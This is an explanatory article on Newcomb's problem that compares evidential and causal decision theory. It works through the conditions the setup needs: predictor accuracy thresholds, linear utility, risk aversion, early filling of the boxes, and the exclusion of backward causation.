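# Newcomb's problem: the standard setup conditions and why each one matters for decision theory

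## Newcomb's problem and the two theories it divides

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person ought to choose given her beliefs and preferences. A participant faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the money in whatever she takes. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record at this task forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The participant knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

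Her choice and the forecast can combine in four ways:

| | Forecast of one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast of two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But if the predictor is reliable, most two-boxers get $1,000 and most one-boxers get $1,000,000. Philosophers have disagreed about which of these facts should determine the choice since the problem was first published.

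William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, invented the problem. He is not known to have published anything about it himself, according to Fernandes's *Problema de Newcomb* (2020). The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 paper that made it famous, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". His version differs slightly from the one above. Both boxes are opaque, and he describes the participant's "enormous confidence" in the predictor without giving a number for its accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make one box transparent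 to simplify the explanation and set the accuracy at 90 percent for their calculations. Many later writers do the same.

### Expected utility against dominance

The two principles in Nozick's title are expected utility and dominance. He restated the conflict between them in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a guest piece for Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, which gives an expected-utility argument for taking one box and a dominance argument for taking both.

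Utility is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to the participant. For the moment, let one dollar count as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. One act dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in the table above, because it is better whether the opaque box is full or empty.

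Dominance needs no probabilities, but it is a sound guide only when the states in the columns of a decision table are independent of the acts in the rows. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a student before an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she has more fun by not studying, so not studying is better in both columns of her table. The reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing.

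A state can be independent of an act in two senses. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it, and probabilistically independent if learning of the act gives no evidence about it. In the exam example, both kinds of independence fail, because studying helps the student to pass and is also a sign that she will. In Newcomb's problem, only causal independence holds, because the participant's choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box but is strong evidence about it.

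Schmidtz and Wright show the difficulty by relabelling the table's columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Neither act dominates any more, although the situation hasn't changed. If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, the new states are probabilistically independent of the act. But they depend causally on it, because once the prediction has been made, the participant's choice makes it right or wrong. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree, more or less, about which kind of independence the columns of such a table need.

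### The two formulas and the sums

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility, using probabilities conditional on doing that act. A conditional probability, written Pr(S | A), is the probability of S on the supposition that A is true. For an act A and possible states S₁, S₂ and so on, the value that EDT assigns is

V(A) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | A) × u(A, Sᵢ)

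where u(A, Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A when the state is Sᵢ, and Σ means that one adds up the results for all the states. Richard Jeffrey worked out this account of preference in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In a later text, *Decision*, he described Newcomb problems as ones in which people see their acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions they would bring about or prevent if they could.

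Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its formula, in the compact version that Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, gives, is

U(A) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ) × u(A, Sᵢ)

where the states must be ones that the act cannot influence. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calls such states dependency hypotheses: each is a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. Newcomb's problem needs only two of them. Either the million is there, and one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, or it is not there, and the acts would bring nothing and $1,000.

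On paper the formulas differ by a single symbol, the "| A" that appears in the first and not in the second. The sums show how much hangs on it. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right given the act chosen, and suppose that R is 0.9 whichever act that is. EDT then gives

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

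so by EDT one-boxing is better by $799,000.

The CDT sum does not use R directly. It uses the participant's probability that the opaque box is full, whatever that is, and the same figure goes into the sum for both acts. Call it p:

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If she thinks the box is probably empty and sets p at 0.3, the expected value is $300,000 for one-boxing and $301,000 for two-boxing. If she is nearly sure the box is full, both figures rise by the same amount. Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 for every value of p, which is the dominance argument in numerical form.

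### The accuracy at which the theories start to disagree

CDT favours two boxes at any accuracy, so the two theories conflict whenever EDT favours one box. That happens when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

The right-hand side is the value of two-boxing, which is a certain $1,000 plus $1,000,000 in the cases where the predictor wrongly expected one-boxing. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, both acts have an expected value of $500,500 under EDT.

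| Accuracy (R) | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is low because the prizes are very unequal. In general, it is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Some authors make the large prize only ten times the small one. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that any accuracy above 0.55 is enough even then.

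Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem even without a highly accurate predictor, though very high accuracy makes the appeal of one-boxing easier to feel. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal, himself a two-boxer, thinks Nozick was mistaken and that many people would still take one. Gallow uses 60 percent in his own version without treating it as a special case. The arithmetic supports them to the extent that someone who one-boxes at 0.99 because she accepts EDT must also one-box at 0.6, where EDT still puts her $199,000 ahead.

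### What a setup condition is for

The calculations so far treat dollars as utilities. They also assume that the predictor is equally accurate whichever act the participant chooses and that nothing else is at stake for her. Philosophers use the problem to test EDT against CDT. For that purpose, the two theories must favour different acts, and the participant must have no reason outside the dispute between them to prefer one act to the other.

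Suppose the player expects to meet the same predictor again next week. If she one-boxes today, the predictor may expect her to do so again and put another million in the box. That would be an ordinary effect of today's choice, so causal decision theory counts it, and a convinced causal decision theorist might one-box without giving up her theory. An observer would therefore learn nothing from her choice about which theory is right.

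Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* rules out several such motives for leaving the $1,000 behind. Its predictor never plays twice with the same person. The box with the $1,000 burns up if the participant leaves it, so she cannot be leaving it for somebody else. The predictor also adds a dollar of clean electricity to the world economy for every dollar it pays out, so she need not worry about whose money she is taking. These conditions matter because a participant who leaves the $1,000 out of kindness has not thereby sided with EDT.

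Four conditions carry most of the weight:

1. The participant's choice is free while she deliberates. She may arrive with an opinion, but she can think again and come to a different one. If she could not, it would be idle to ask what she ought to do.
2. The predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT needs an accuracy for each act, and a good overall record does not guarantee that both are good.
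3. Utility is linear in money. Each further dollar is worth as much to her as the last, and the outcomes differ for her in nothing except money.
4. She plays once, and her choice has no bearing on later plays, whether her own or anyone else's.

Three more conditions support them:

5. The predictor fills the boxes beforehand, and nothing the participant does afterwards can change what is in them. David Lewis observed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that what really matters here is causal independence, and that an early prediction is just one good way of securing it.
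6. She does not know what is in the opaque box. If she did, her choice would give her no further evidence about it, and EDT would join CDT in favouring two boxes.
7. The accuracy applies to her. Nothing she knows about herself or about the predictor's method gives her reason to think that the forecast is more or less reliable in her own case than R.

Newcomb's problem does not depend on the boxes. In Gallow's version, an evil genius has handed you an envelope with a cheque in it, and you must decide whether to give her £1,000. Years ago she scanned your brain, and she wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay and for £1,000 if she predicted that you would not. Paying corresponds to one-boxing. She is equally reliable for people who pay and people who refuse, and Gallow explicitly assumes that value is linear in sterling. The two theories still conflict because this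 version keeps those conditions.

### Three published lists

Several philosophers have listed the conditions a decision must meet to count as a Newcomb problem, and their lists differ in length and purpose. Two of these lists, one by José Luis Bermúdez and one by James Joyce, appeared in Ahmed's 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*.

Bermúdez gives five conditions, which thiagovscoelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, sets out. In terms of the boxes they come to this:

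- Two-boxing pays more than one-boxing in each state.
- One-boxing with a full box pays more than two-boxing with an empty one.
- The act has no causal influence on the state.
- Each state depends probabilistically on the matching act.
- EDT favours one-boxing and CDT favours two-boxing.

The last condition, the requirement of conflict, does not follow from the other four. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.5001 satisfies those four, but under EDT, two-boxing still has the higher expected value, $500,900 against $500,100 for one-boxing. With the standard prizes, conflict requires an accuracy above 0.5005. Bermúdez wanted a pattern for testing supposed Newcomb problems from ordinary life, and he concluded that none of those proposed so far fits it.

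Joyce's list also has five conditions, and it is more concrete. The first, as Gallow quotes it, is that each possible act has a corresponding type of brain state, and the participant is certain that she will do the act if and only if she was in that state earlier. The second is that the prediction correlates with the brain state. Neal matches the other three to his own conditions that the predictor fills the boxes based on the prediction, that the accuracy holds and applies to the participant, and that she remains free to reconsider. Joyce allows the accuracy to differ somewhat between one-boxers and two-boxers. Unlike Bermúdez, he does not include the conflict in the definition, though Gallow notes that Joyce's conditions imply it.

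Neal's list, from August 2026, is the longest, with thirteen conditions. Neal, a statistician, wants a version of the problem that someone could actually stage, so he specifies an examination room, a deliberation room with pencil and paper, and a pool of participants that includes people who choose each way. He omits Joyce's condition about brain states because he thinks it unduly restricts how the predictor may work. His list includes all seven conditions above. On Neal's matching, linear utility and single play have no counterpart among Joyce's five conditions, and Bermúdez requires only that the payoffs be ranked in a certain order. Neal's conditions do not specify how high R must be, which he treats as a separate question.

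Neal calls most of his conditions uncontroversial, but adds that authors seldom, if ever, state some of them. The 2018 collection suggests that readers can't always be left to supply the missing conditions themselves. Joyce complains there that authors have not been clear enough about which decision they are discussing, and Gallow, after reading the whole volume, found it hard to disagree. For instance, Huw Price and Yang Liu argue in their chapter that the participant should regard her one-boxing as a cause of the earlier forecast. If she does, EDT and CDT both favour one box, and what Price and Liu call Newcomb's problem does not meet Joyce's or Bermúdez's definition of a Newcomb problem.

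## Setting the payoffs so that utility is linear in money

Using dollar amounts as utilities in the two formulas requires two assumptions. The first is that the participant cares only about how much money she takes home. The second is that equal sums add equal utility, so that an extra $1,000 is worth as much to someone who has just won a million as to someone who has won nothing. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A participant may care only about her winnings but need the first thousand dollars far more than the rest, or she may value every dollar equally but also badly want to prove the predictor wrong.

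In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells adopts the second assumption "for simplicity" in a footnote. Neal states both assumptions and calls the second "just a convenience". How far that is right depends on what happens to the accuracy threshold without the second assumption.

### The threshold for any utility function

Write M for $1,000,000, K for $1,000 and u for the participant's utility function, which assigns a utility to each sum she might win. If the predictor's accuracy is R for both acts, EDT gives

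V(one-boxing) = R × u(M) + (1 − R) × u(0)

V(two-boxing) = (1 − R) × u(M + K) + R × u(K)

One-boxing comes out ahead when the first value exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in R turns that into

R × [u(M) − u(0) + u(M + K) − u(K)] > u(M + K) − u(0)

and dividing by the bracket on the left gives the threshold:

R > [u(M + K) − u(0)] / [u(M) − u(0) + u(M + K) − u(K)]

As long as she prefers more money to less, this fraction lies strictly between one half and 1. It is below 1 because she values a million more than a thousand, and above one half because she always places some value on the extra thousand. An unusual utility function can therefore change the point at which EDT starts to favour one box, but the conflict will always arise if the predictor is accurate enough.

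Here are three participants who differ only in what money is worth to them:

| Participant | u($0) | u($1,000) | u($1,000,000) | u($1,001,000) | Threshold for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility linear in money | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.5005 |
| Utility is the square root of winnings | 0 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 1,000.5 | about 0.508 |
| Needs exactly $1,000 for treatment | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.001 | about 0.909 |

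The scale of each row is arbitrary, and only the ratios between differences matter. Decision theorists infer those ratios from a person's choices among gambles. The third participant's 0.9 means that she is indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 90 percent chance of $1,000,000. That would be an odd preference for most people, but she needs the treatment and has no other way to pay for it, so the rest of the million adds only 0.1.

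The square root makes almost no difference, but the treatment makes a large one. At an accuracy of 0.9, the third participant's expected utility under EDT is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 × 1.001 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9101 for two-boxing. EDT therefore narrowly favours two-boxing, as CDT always does, and her choice no longer distinguishes between the theories. At an accuracy of 0.99, the EDT values are 0.99 for one-boxing and about 0.901 for two-boxing, so the theories disagree again.

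This result can arise when a participant desperately needs a small sum, and also when she needs exactly $1,001,000. In the second case, suppose her utilities for $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 are 0, 0.001, 0.1 and 1. EDT then recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.910, because only two-boxing gives her any chance of the full amount. At an accuracy of 0.9, it recommends two-boxing, even though she gets the full amount only if the predictor is wrong.

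In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis stated the rule of one half plus half the ratio of the prizes in terms of what they are worth to the agent, and noted that diminishing marginal value might raise that ratio somewhat. His formula is exact only if the thousand adds the same value with or without the million. For the treatment participant it gives 0.95, which is too high, because it counts the thousand as worth 0.9 even when she also has the million. Lewis also noted that if the ratio is high enough, the theories agree that everyone should take the thousand. He was willing to call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't qualify under Bermúdez's list, which requires the theories to conflict.

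Other figures in the literature also depend on linearity. Wells calculates that a follower of EDT who faces a 90 percent accurate predictor would pay up to $799,000 not to see inside the opaque box before choosing, because once she had looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. The treatment participant would pay nothing, because at that accuracy she would take both boxes whether or not she looked.

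### What the dominance argument needs

CDT's side of the dispute requires much less. If p is the participant's probability that the opaque box is full, two-boxing leads by

U(two-boxing) − U(one-boxing) = p × [u(M + K) − u(M)] + (1 − p) × [u(K) − u(0)]

Both brackets are positive if more money is better, whatever the shape of the utility function. For the treatment participant, the lead ranges from 0.9, if she is certain that the box is empty, to 0.001, if she is certain that it is full. Linearity therefore matters only for EDT's half of the conflict.

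William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested in a letter to *Scientific American* that differences in utility could explain the whole disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that people who choose differently in Newcomb's problem need not differ in their choices among ordinary gambles, which are used to measure utility. The threshold supports Nozick. For EDT to favour two boxes at an accuracy of 0.99, a participant for whom the thousand adds next to nothing to a million must value a sure $1,000 about as highly as a 99 percent chance of $1,000,000. Someone who would much rather have the gamble but still takes both boxes has some other reason.

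Linearity also matters to the case for one-boxing. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing as the only rational choice, provided that utilities are linear over the range of the problem. It argues that someone who has decided to take both boxes can justify this only by the aim of getting more than she would have got by one-boxing. The aim of getting at least $1,000 doesn't justify it, since she thinks one-boxing would very probably bring her that too. But if the predictor is 90 percent accurate, the treatment participant can justify taking both boxes by the aim of being certain of the treatment money, since one-boxing would leave her with a one-in-ten chance of going without.

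### Changing the sums

Neal calls linearity a convenience because, if utility isn't linear in money, one can choose different amounts of money to restore the same ratios between differences in utility. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) gives the same reason for treating money values as utilities.

For the square-root participant, the adjustment takes slightly more than changing the sums in the two boxes. In the standard problem with linear utility, the utilities of the four outcomes are in the proportions 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,001. To give her utilities in those proportions, the outcomes have to pay $0, $1, $1,000,000 and $1,002,001, the squares of those numbers. The contents of the transparent box must then be worth $1 if the opaque box is empty and $2,001 if it is full. A voucher whose value depends on the prediction could do this. Her choice would still not affect the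 voucher's value, and her threshold would again be exactly 0.5005.

Using lottery tickets instead of money would make the agent's utility linear in the payoffs without anyone having to know her utility function. The transparent box would hold one ticket and the opaque box either 1,000 tickets or none, for a draw with 1,001 tickets and a single prize. If she maximises expected utility and wants only the prize, every ticket is worth the same to her, because each adds the same amount to her chance of winning.

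Most authors pick sums that suit them. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) specifies only "a small sum" and "a large sum". The version in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) has $1 in one box and $10 or nothing in the other. Neal suggests that authors who reduce the ratio of the prizes from 1,000 to 100 or 10 may do so to make linearity more plausible. A lower ratio raises the threshold, to 0.505 for a ratio of 100 and 0.55 for a ratio of 10. The absolute size of the sums probably matters more for linearity than their ratio, since hardly anyone values their tenth dollar noticeably less than their first.

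If the prizes are nearly equal, the conflict between EDT and CDT can vanish even with linear utility. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) describes a case with $980,000 in the transparent box, $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque one, and a 99 percent accurate predictor. Both acts have an expected value of $990,000 under EDT, so EDT is indifferent between them, while under CDT two-boxing is worth $980,000 more.

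This counts against a test that Schmidtz and Wright propose. They say, correctly, that if we had absolute confidence in dominance reasoning, we would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only a dollar. They add that if we had absolute confidence in expected utility reasoning, we would take one box even if the transparent one held close to a million. That is wrong at the 90 percent accuracy they use elsewhere in the essay. At that accuracy, EDT recommends taking both boxes once the transparent box holds more than $800,000, so a one-boxer who changes her mind at $900,000 may still be following EDT.

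### Risk aversion

A square-root utility function is one form of risk aversion. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) treats this form as uncontroversial. Most people would refuse to pay €100,000 for a bet on a fair coin that returns €200,000 or nothing, and any expected utility theory can explain this by assuming that money has diminishing marginal value. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether someone may reasonably be averse to risk in utility itself.

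Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows it. To value an act, one starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person the function shrinks those probabilities, for instance by squaring them. Solomon uses a causal version of the theory to defend CDT in other puzzles about predictors, but the formula is easy to apply to Newcomb's problem. With utility linear in money, an accuracy of 0.9 and EDT's conditional probabilities, it gives

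one-boxing: 0 + 0.9² × 1,000,000 = 810,000

two-boxing: 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 11,000

Squaring the probabilities lowers the value of both acts but leaves the gap between them at 799,000. The threshold also stays at 0.5005, because R² − (1 − R)² equals 2R − 1, the same as R − (1 − R). Other functions would shift the threshold. In the causal version, two-boxing still leads by 1,000 whatever the participant's probability that the box is full, so this kind of caution leaves the conflict unchanged.

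Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, says that writers on EDT and CDT often assume risk neutrality without argument, for brevity or from "a lack of imagination". He argues that EDT in practice requires risk neutrality in moral decisions. The world probably contains a vast number of decision-makers who are similar to you and face similar choices. If you choose a risky option, that is evidence that many of them do too, so under EDT you are in effect comparing many repetitions of the risky option with many of the safe one. Over enough repetitions, the option with the higher expected value is almost certain to do better in total, and even a risk-averse person will usually prefer it.

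The argument works only for someone who values the results of those distant choices as much as the results of her own, so it doesn't apply to a participant who cares only about her own winnings.

### Motives other than the participant's own money

The prize can be something other than money, and it can go to someone other than the participant. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues call Moral Newcomb, one box holds a dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the other holds ten doses or none. If every life counts equally, the threshold is again 0.55. But an altruist may also care about people elsewhere, and MacAskill and colleagues, like Wilkinson, assume that similar agents elsewhere face similar problems. One-boxing is then also evidence that those agents will get good outcomes, which raises the stakes for EDT. Her choice has no effect on theirs, so the stakes for CDT stay the same, and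 the two theories still disagree.

Some motives end the disagreement between CDT and EDT, and CDT's advice is much easier to change than EDT's. With the standard prizes and an accuracy of 0.9, a side benefit of two-boxing would have to be worth more than $799,000 to change EDT's advice, but a side benefit of one-boxing worth $1,001 is enough to make CDT favour one box too.

Neal rules out concern for the predictor's wealth and for what other participants receive. Mild concern for the predictor would not change either theory's advice. If the participant counts each dollar the predictor pays out as a 50-cent loss to herself, every payoff is simply worth half as much to her. The order of the payoffs reverses only if she minds the predictor's losses more than she values her own gains. She is more likely to want to leave the $1,000 for somebody poorer, and the burning box in Arbital's version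 removes that motive.

A wish to look rational can favor either choice, depending on the audience. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a philosophy student's friends scoff at a contestant who takes one box and approve when the student takes both. With the standard prizes and the story's 99 percent accurate predictor, the friends' approval would have to be worth more than $979,000 to make a follower of EDT take both boxes. If the audience admired one-boxers instead, approval worth just over $1,000 would be enough to make a follower of CDT take one.

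When the prizes are small, almost any other motive can decide the choice. If the boxes hold $1 and $10 and the accuracy is 0.9, EDT favours one-boxing by $7 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1, and a participant might well give up either sum to please a friend. People also seem to respond to the size of the stakes even when neither theory's verdict changes. In a study by MacAskill and colleagues, subjects were more likely to one-box if the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

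Curiosity poses little threat here. The participant takes the opaque box whichever act she chooses, so she will learn what was in it and what the predictor forecast. Curiosity matters only if one act would teach her something that the other would not.

Wanting to beat the predictor is a bigger problem for the assumption that utility is linear in money. Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner's column that he would take both boxes without hesitation, fully expecting to lose the million, as "a vote, however futile, for free will". He chose the act that CDT favours, but for a reason unrelated to CDT. Nozick noticed that nobody had written in with the opposite argument, that you should take one box because you will either get the million or show that the predictor is fallible, and both are desirable.

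That argument can defeat dominance. Suppose that catching the predictor in a mistake is worth $10,000 to the participant. If the opaque box is empty, one-boxing now brings her $10,000 worth of satisfaction, and two-boxing brings $1,000. If the box is full, two-boxing is still better, so neither act dominates. With a probability of 0.3 that the box is full, the CDT values are

U(one-boxing) = 0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.7 × $10,000 = $307,000

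U(two-boxing) = 0.3 × $1,011,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $304,000

and CDT joins EDT in favouring one box. The advice may not last. As she leans towards one-boxing, she gains evidence that the predictor foresaw it and that the box is full, and once that probability passes 0.45, CDT favours two boxes again. Solomon calls this kind of reversal decision-instability. The standard problem avoids it only if the participant doesn't care whether the predictor turns out to be right.

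## Filling the boxes before the choice and keeping them beyond its influence

Whatever the money is worth to the participant, the dominance argument holds the contents of the opaque box fixed and compares her two acts. It can do so only if her choice has no effect on the contents. The usual way to guarantee this is to put the events in a strict order, which Neal gives in more detail than most authors:

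1. Examination: the predictor observes the participant by means that leave her thinking as it was, apart from mundane effects such as boredom.
2. Prediction: the predictor forecasts her choice from the examination and perhaps from her history.
3. Filling: the predictor puts the million in the opaque box or leaves it empty, and nobody can change the contents afterwards.
4. Deliberation: she enters another room and has ample time to think.
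5. Choice: she takes one box or both and keeps what is inside.

### What CDT's argument needs

The CDT sum uses one probability of a full box for both acts. Suppose instead that her act made a difference. Write f₁ for the chance that the box is full if she one-boxes and f₂ for the chance if she two-boxes, where any gap between them is an effect of what she does. Then

U(one-boxing) = f₁ × $1,000,000

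U(two-boxing) = f₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and CDT favours one-boxing as soon as f₁ − f₂ is greater than 0.001. That is a very small influence. If there were a one-in-a-hundred chance that an assistant would overhear her choice and alter the box to match it, CDT would put one-boxing ahead by $9,000. EDT would also favour one-boxing, and the case would no longer separate the two theories.

As David Lewis observed, filling the boxes early is only one way to secure this independence. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, agrees that the order is inessential and only makes the lack of influence vivid. A predictor could examine the participant on Monday, let her choose on Tuesday, and fill the box on Wednesday, as long as no news of her choice reached the predictor. Under CDT, she should still take both boxes. But she would have to trust that nothing would leak, and filling the box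 on Monday removes that worry.

### Backward causation

Early filling guarantees independence only if effects never come before their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) describes backward causation as the idea that the usual order of cause and effect is contingent, so that in some cases the effect could come first. Nozick said in his 1969 paper that he would not consider such influences.

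He had good reason to exclude them. If the participant's choice caused the earlier forecast with a reliability of 0.9, f₁ would be 0.9 and f₂ would be 0.1. CDT's values would then be the same as EDT's, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Spohn, who also excludes backward causation, says nobody has ever doubted that it would make one-boxing right.

Even a small credence in backward causation can lead CDT to recommend one-boxing. Suppose the participant gives probability c to her choice influencing the past in this way, and otherwise thinks it has no influence. CDT then puts one-boxing ahead by c × $800,000 − $1,000, which is positive once c exceeds 0.00125, or one in 800. A cautious person might well give that much credence to such a strange possibility, particularly after watching the predictor succeed repeatedly. The setup must therefore exclude backward causation, and the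 participant must be confident that it does. Neal accordingly requires her to be sure enough of the setup to ignore the possibility that she is mistaken about it.

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, J. L. Mackie (1977) held that causal rather than probabilistic dependence is what matters in the problem. He allowed that one could defend one-boxing by supposing that the choice brings about the past, but called this an "extravagant assumption" (quoted in Schmidt 1998, *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*). He ultimately thought that no conceivable situation fits everything one would naturally take the problem to specify.

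Schmidt complains that Mackie gives no argument against backward causation here, and tells a story meant to show that it is possible. A man wakes on his birthday to find two open boxes. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty, but it holds a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, made out for either £1,000,000 or nothing. He has one minute to take the £1,000 or leave it to burn. His universe is deterministic and governed by classical physics. The predictors are "dwarfs", creatures in the same universe who are far smaller than the particles in his body. They measure those particles so precisely that they can work out his behaviour up to 24 hours ahead, and they write the tiny cheque about a day before he decides.

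Schmidt accepts that the state of the particles on the day before causes both the forecast and the choice, so nothing in this story travels into the past. But he argues that people used to the dwarfs would naturally say that the player's choice influenced the cheque, and that this would be the best description for ordinary human purposes. The player leaves the £1,000 so that the dwarfs will have written the cheque for a million, and we normally count a means as a cause of its end. Schmidt also imagines a version in which tiny robots kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. He expects a court to convict a player who knows this and takes the money anyway.

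To avoid paradoxes, the setup limits the player's influence to 24 hours into the past, while the dwarfs need at least 24 hours and one minute to produce anything a human could notice. They therefore can't tell the player what is on the cheque in time for him to act on it.

The court case is weaker than it looks, because Schmidt writes the verdict himself. The player's lawyer argues that taking the money was only a symptom of the state of the world, and a two-boxing judge could agree that taking it killed no one. The dwarfs' advice also fits CDT fairly well. They recommend leaving the £1,000 if the player asks before the dwarfs have made their prediction, and say that later advice would be futile. Early advice can affect both the prediction and the choice by ordinary forward causation. Neal sees no backward causation, in the ordinary sense, in the story.

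Even if Schmidt is right about the word "cause", his story doesn't support EDT over CDT. A causal decision theorist who accepted his usage would also leave the £1,000, while one who rejected it would treat the case as an ordinary Newcomb problem and take the money.

### Time to think must come after the filling

Before the examination, the participant can still affect the forecast, so CDT gives different advice. Suppose she can bind herself to one-box, and that this would raise the chance of a full box from 0.1 to 0.9. If she stays unbound, she expects to take both boxes when the time comes. CDT values her options at

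binding herself: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

staying unbound: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the binding. This is the same figure by which EDT prefers one-boxing to two-boxing when the predictor is 90 percent accurate. At this stage the link between her future act and the contents of the box runs through something she can still change, and CDT gives it full weight.

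She could bind herself by leaving $2,000 with a lawyer, which she would forfeit if she took the transparent box. Once the boxes are full, she will regret this and would pay the lawyer up to $1,000 to release her, whatever is in the opaque box, because that is what the transparent box is worth to her. It is consistent to buy the contract and later want to escape it, because by then the contract has already had whatever effect it was going to have on the predictor.

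Merely resolving to one-box may not work. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Spohn discusses at length, shows why. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. You would gladly put up with the sickness for $10,000, but it is hard to form the intention because you know that by noon you will have no reason to drink.

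*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) describes a Newcomb participant who convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that the predictor must be convinced too, and then takes both. A good predictor will usually have foreseen that she would take both.

If the participant did all her thinking before the prediction, her reasoning could help to cause it, and CDT would count that effect. Neal therefore calls it crucial that she has ample time to think after the boxes are irrevocably set. He rejects Peter Slezak's proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, because nobody can deliberate in under half a second. He also objects to Schmidt's one-minute limit, arguing that if the argument needs so short a limit, Schmidt's paper refutes itself, since it clearly took more than a minute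 to write.

The setup allows the chooser's years of reading about the problem to have shaped the prediction, as long as she can reconsider after the box is filled, when her thoughts can no longer affect its contents.

### Does the decision begin before the prediction?

Two defences of one-boxing deny that the agent really makes the decision in the room where they deliberate. Both use ordinary forward causation, and Spohn presents his as an application of CDT.

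Spohn separates the act of taking the boxes from the decision that causes it. He uses "decision" to mean a whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention to act. If that state comes before the prediction, it can cause both the prediction and the act. Deciding to one-box then helps put the million in the box, and CDT recommends deciding that way.

Spohn compares two stories about smoking. In the familiar one, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. A person who already has the desire may as well smoke. In Spohn's variant, the desire to smoke causes the cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational person who knew this would avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the second story.

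Spohn's account faces an obvious difficulty when a participant first hears of the game while standing in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that she may have been committed all along and only discovers it by deliberating. He compares this to the many beliefs people have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that being decided without having considered the matter sounds strange, and that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

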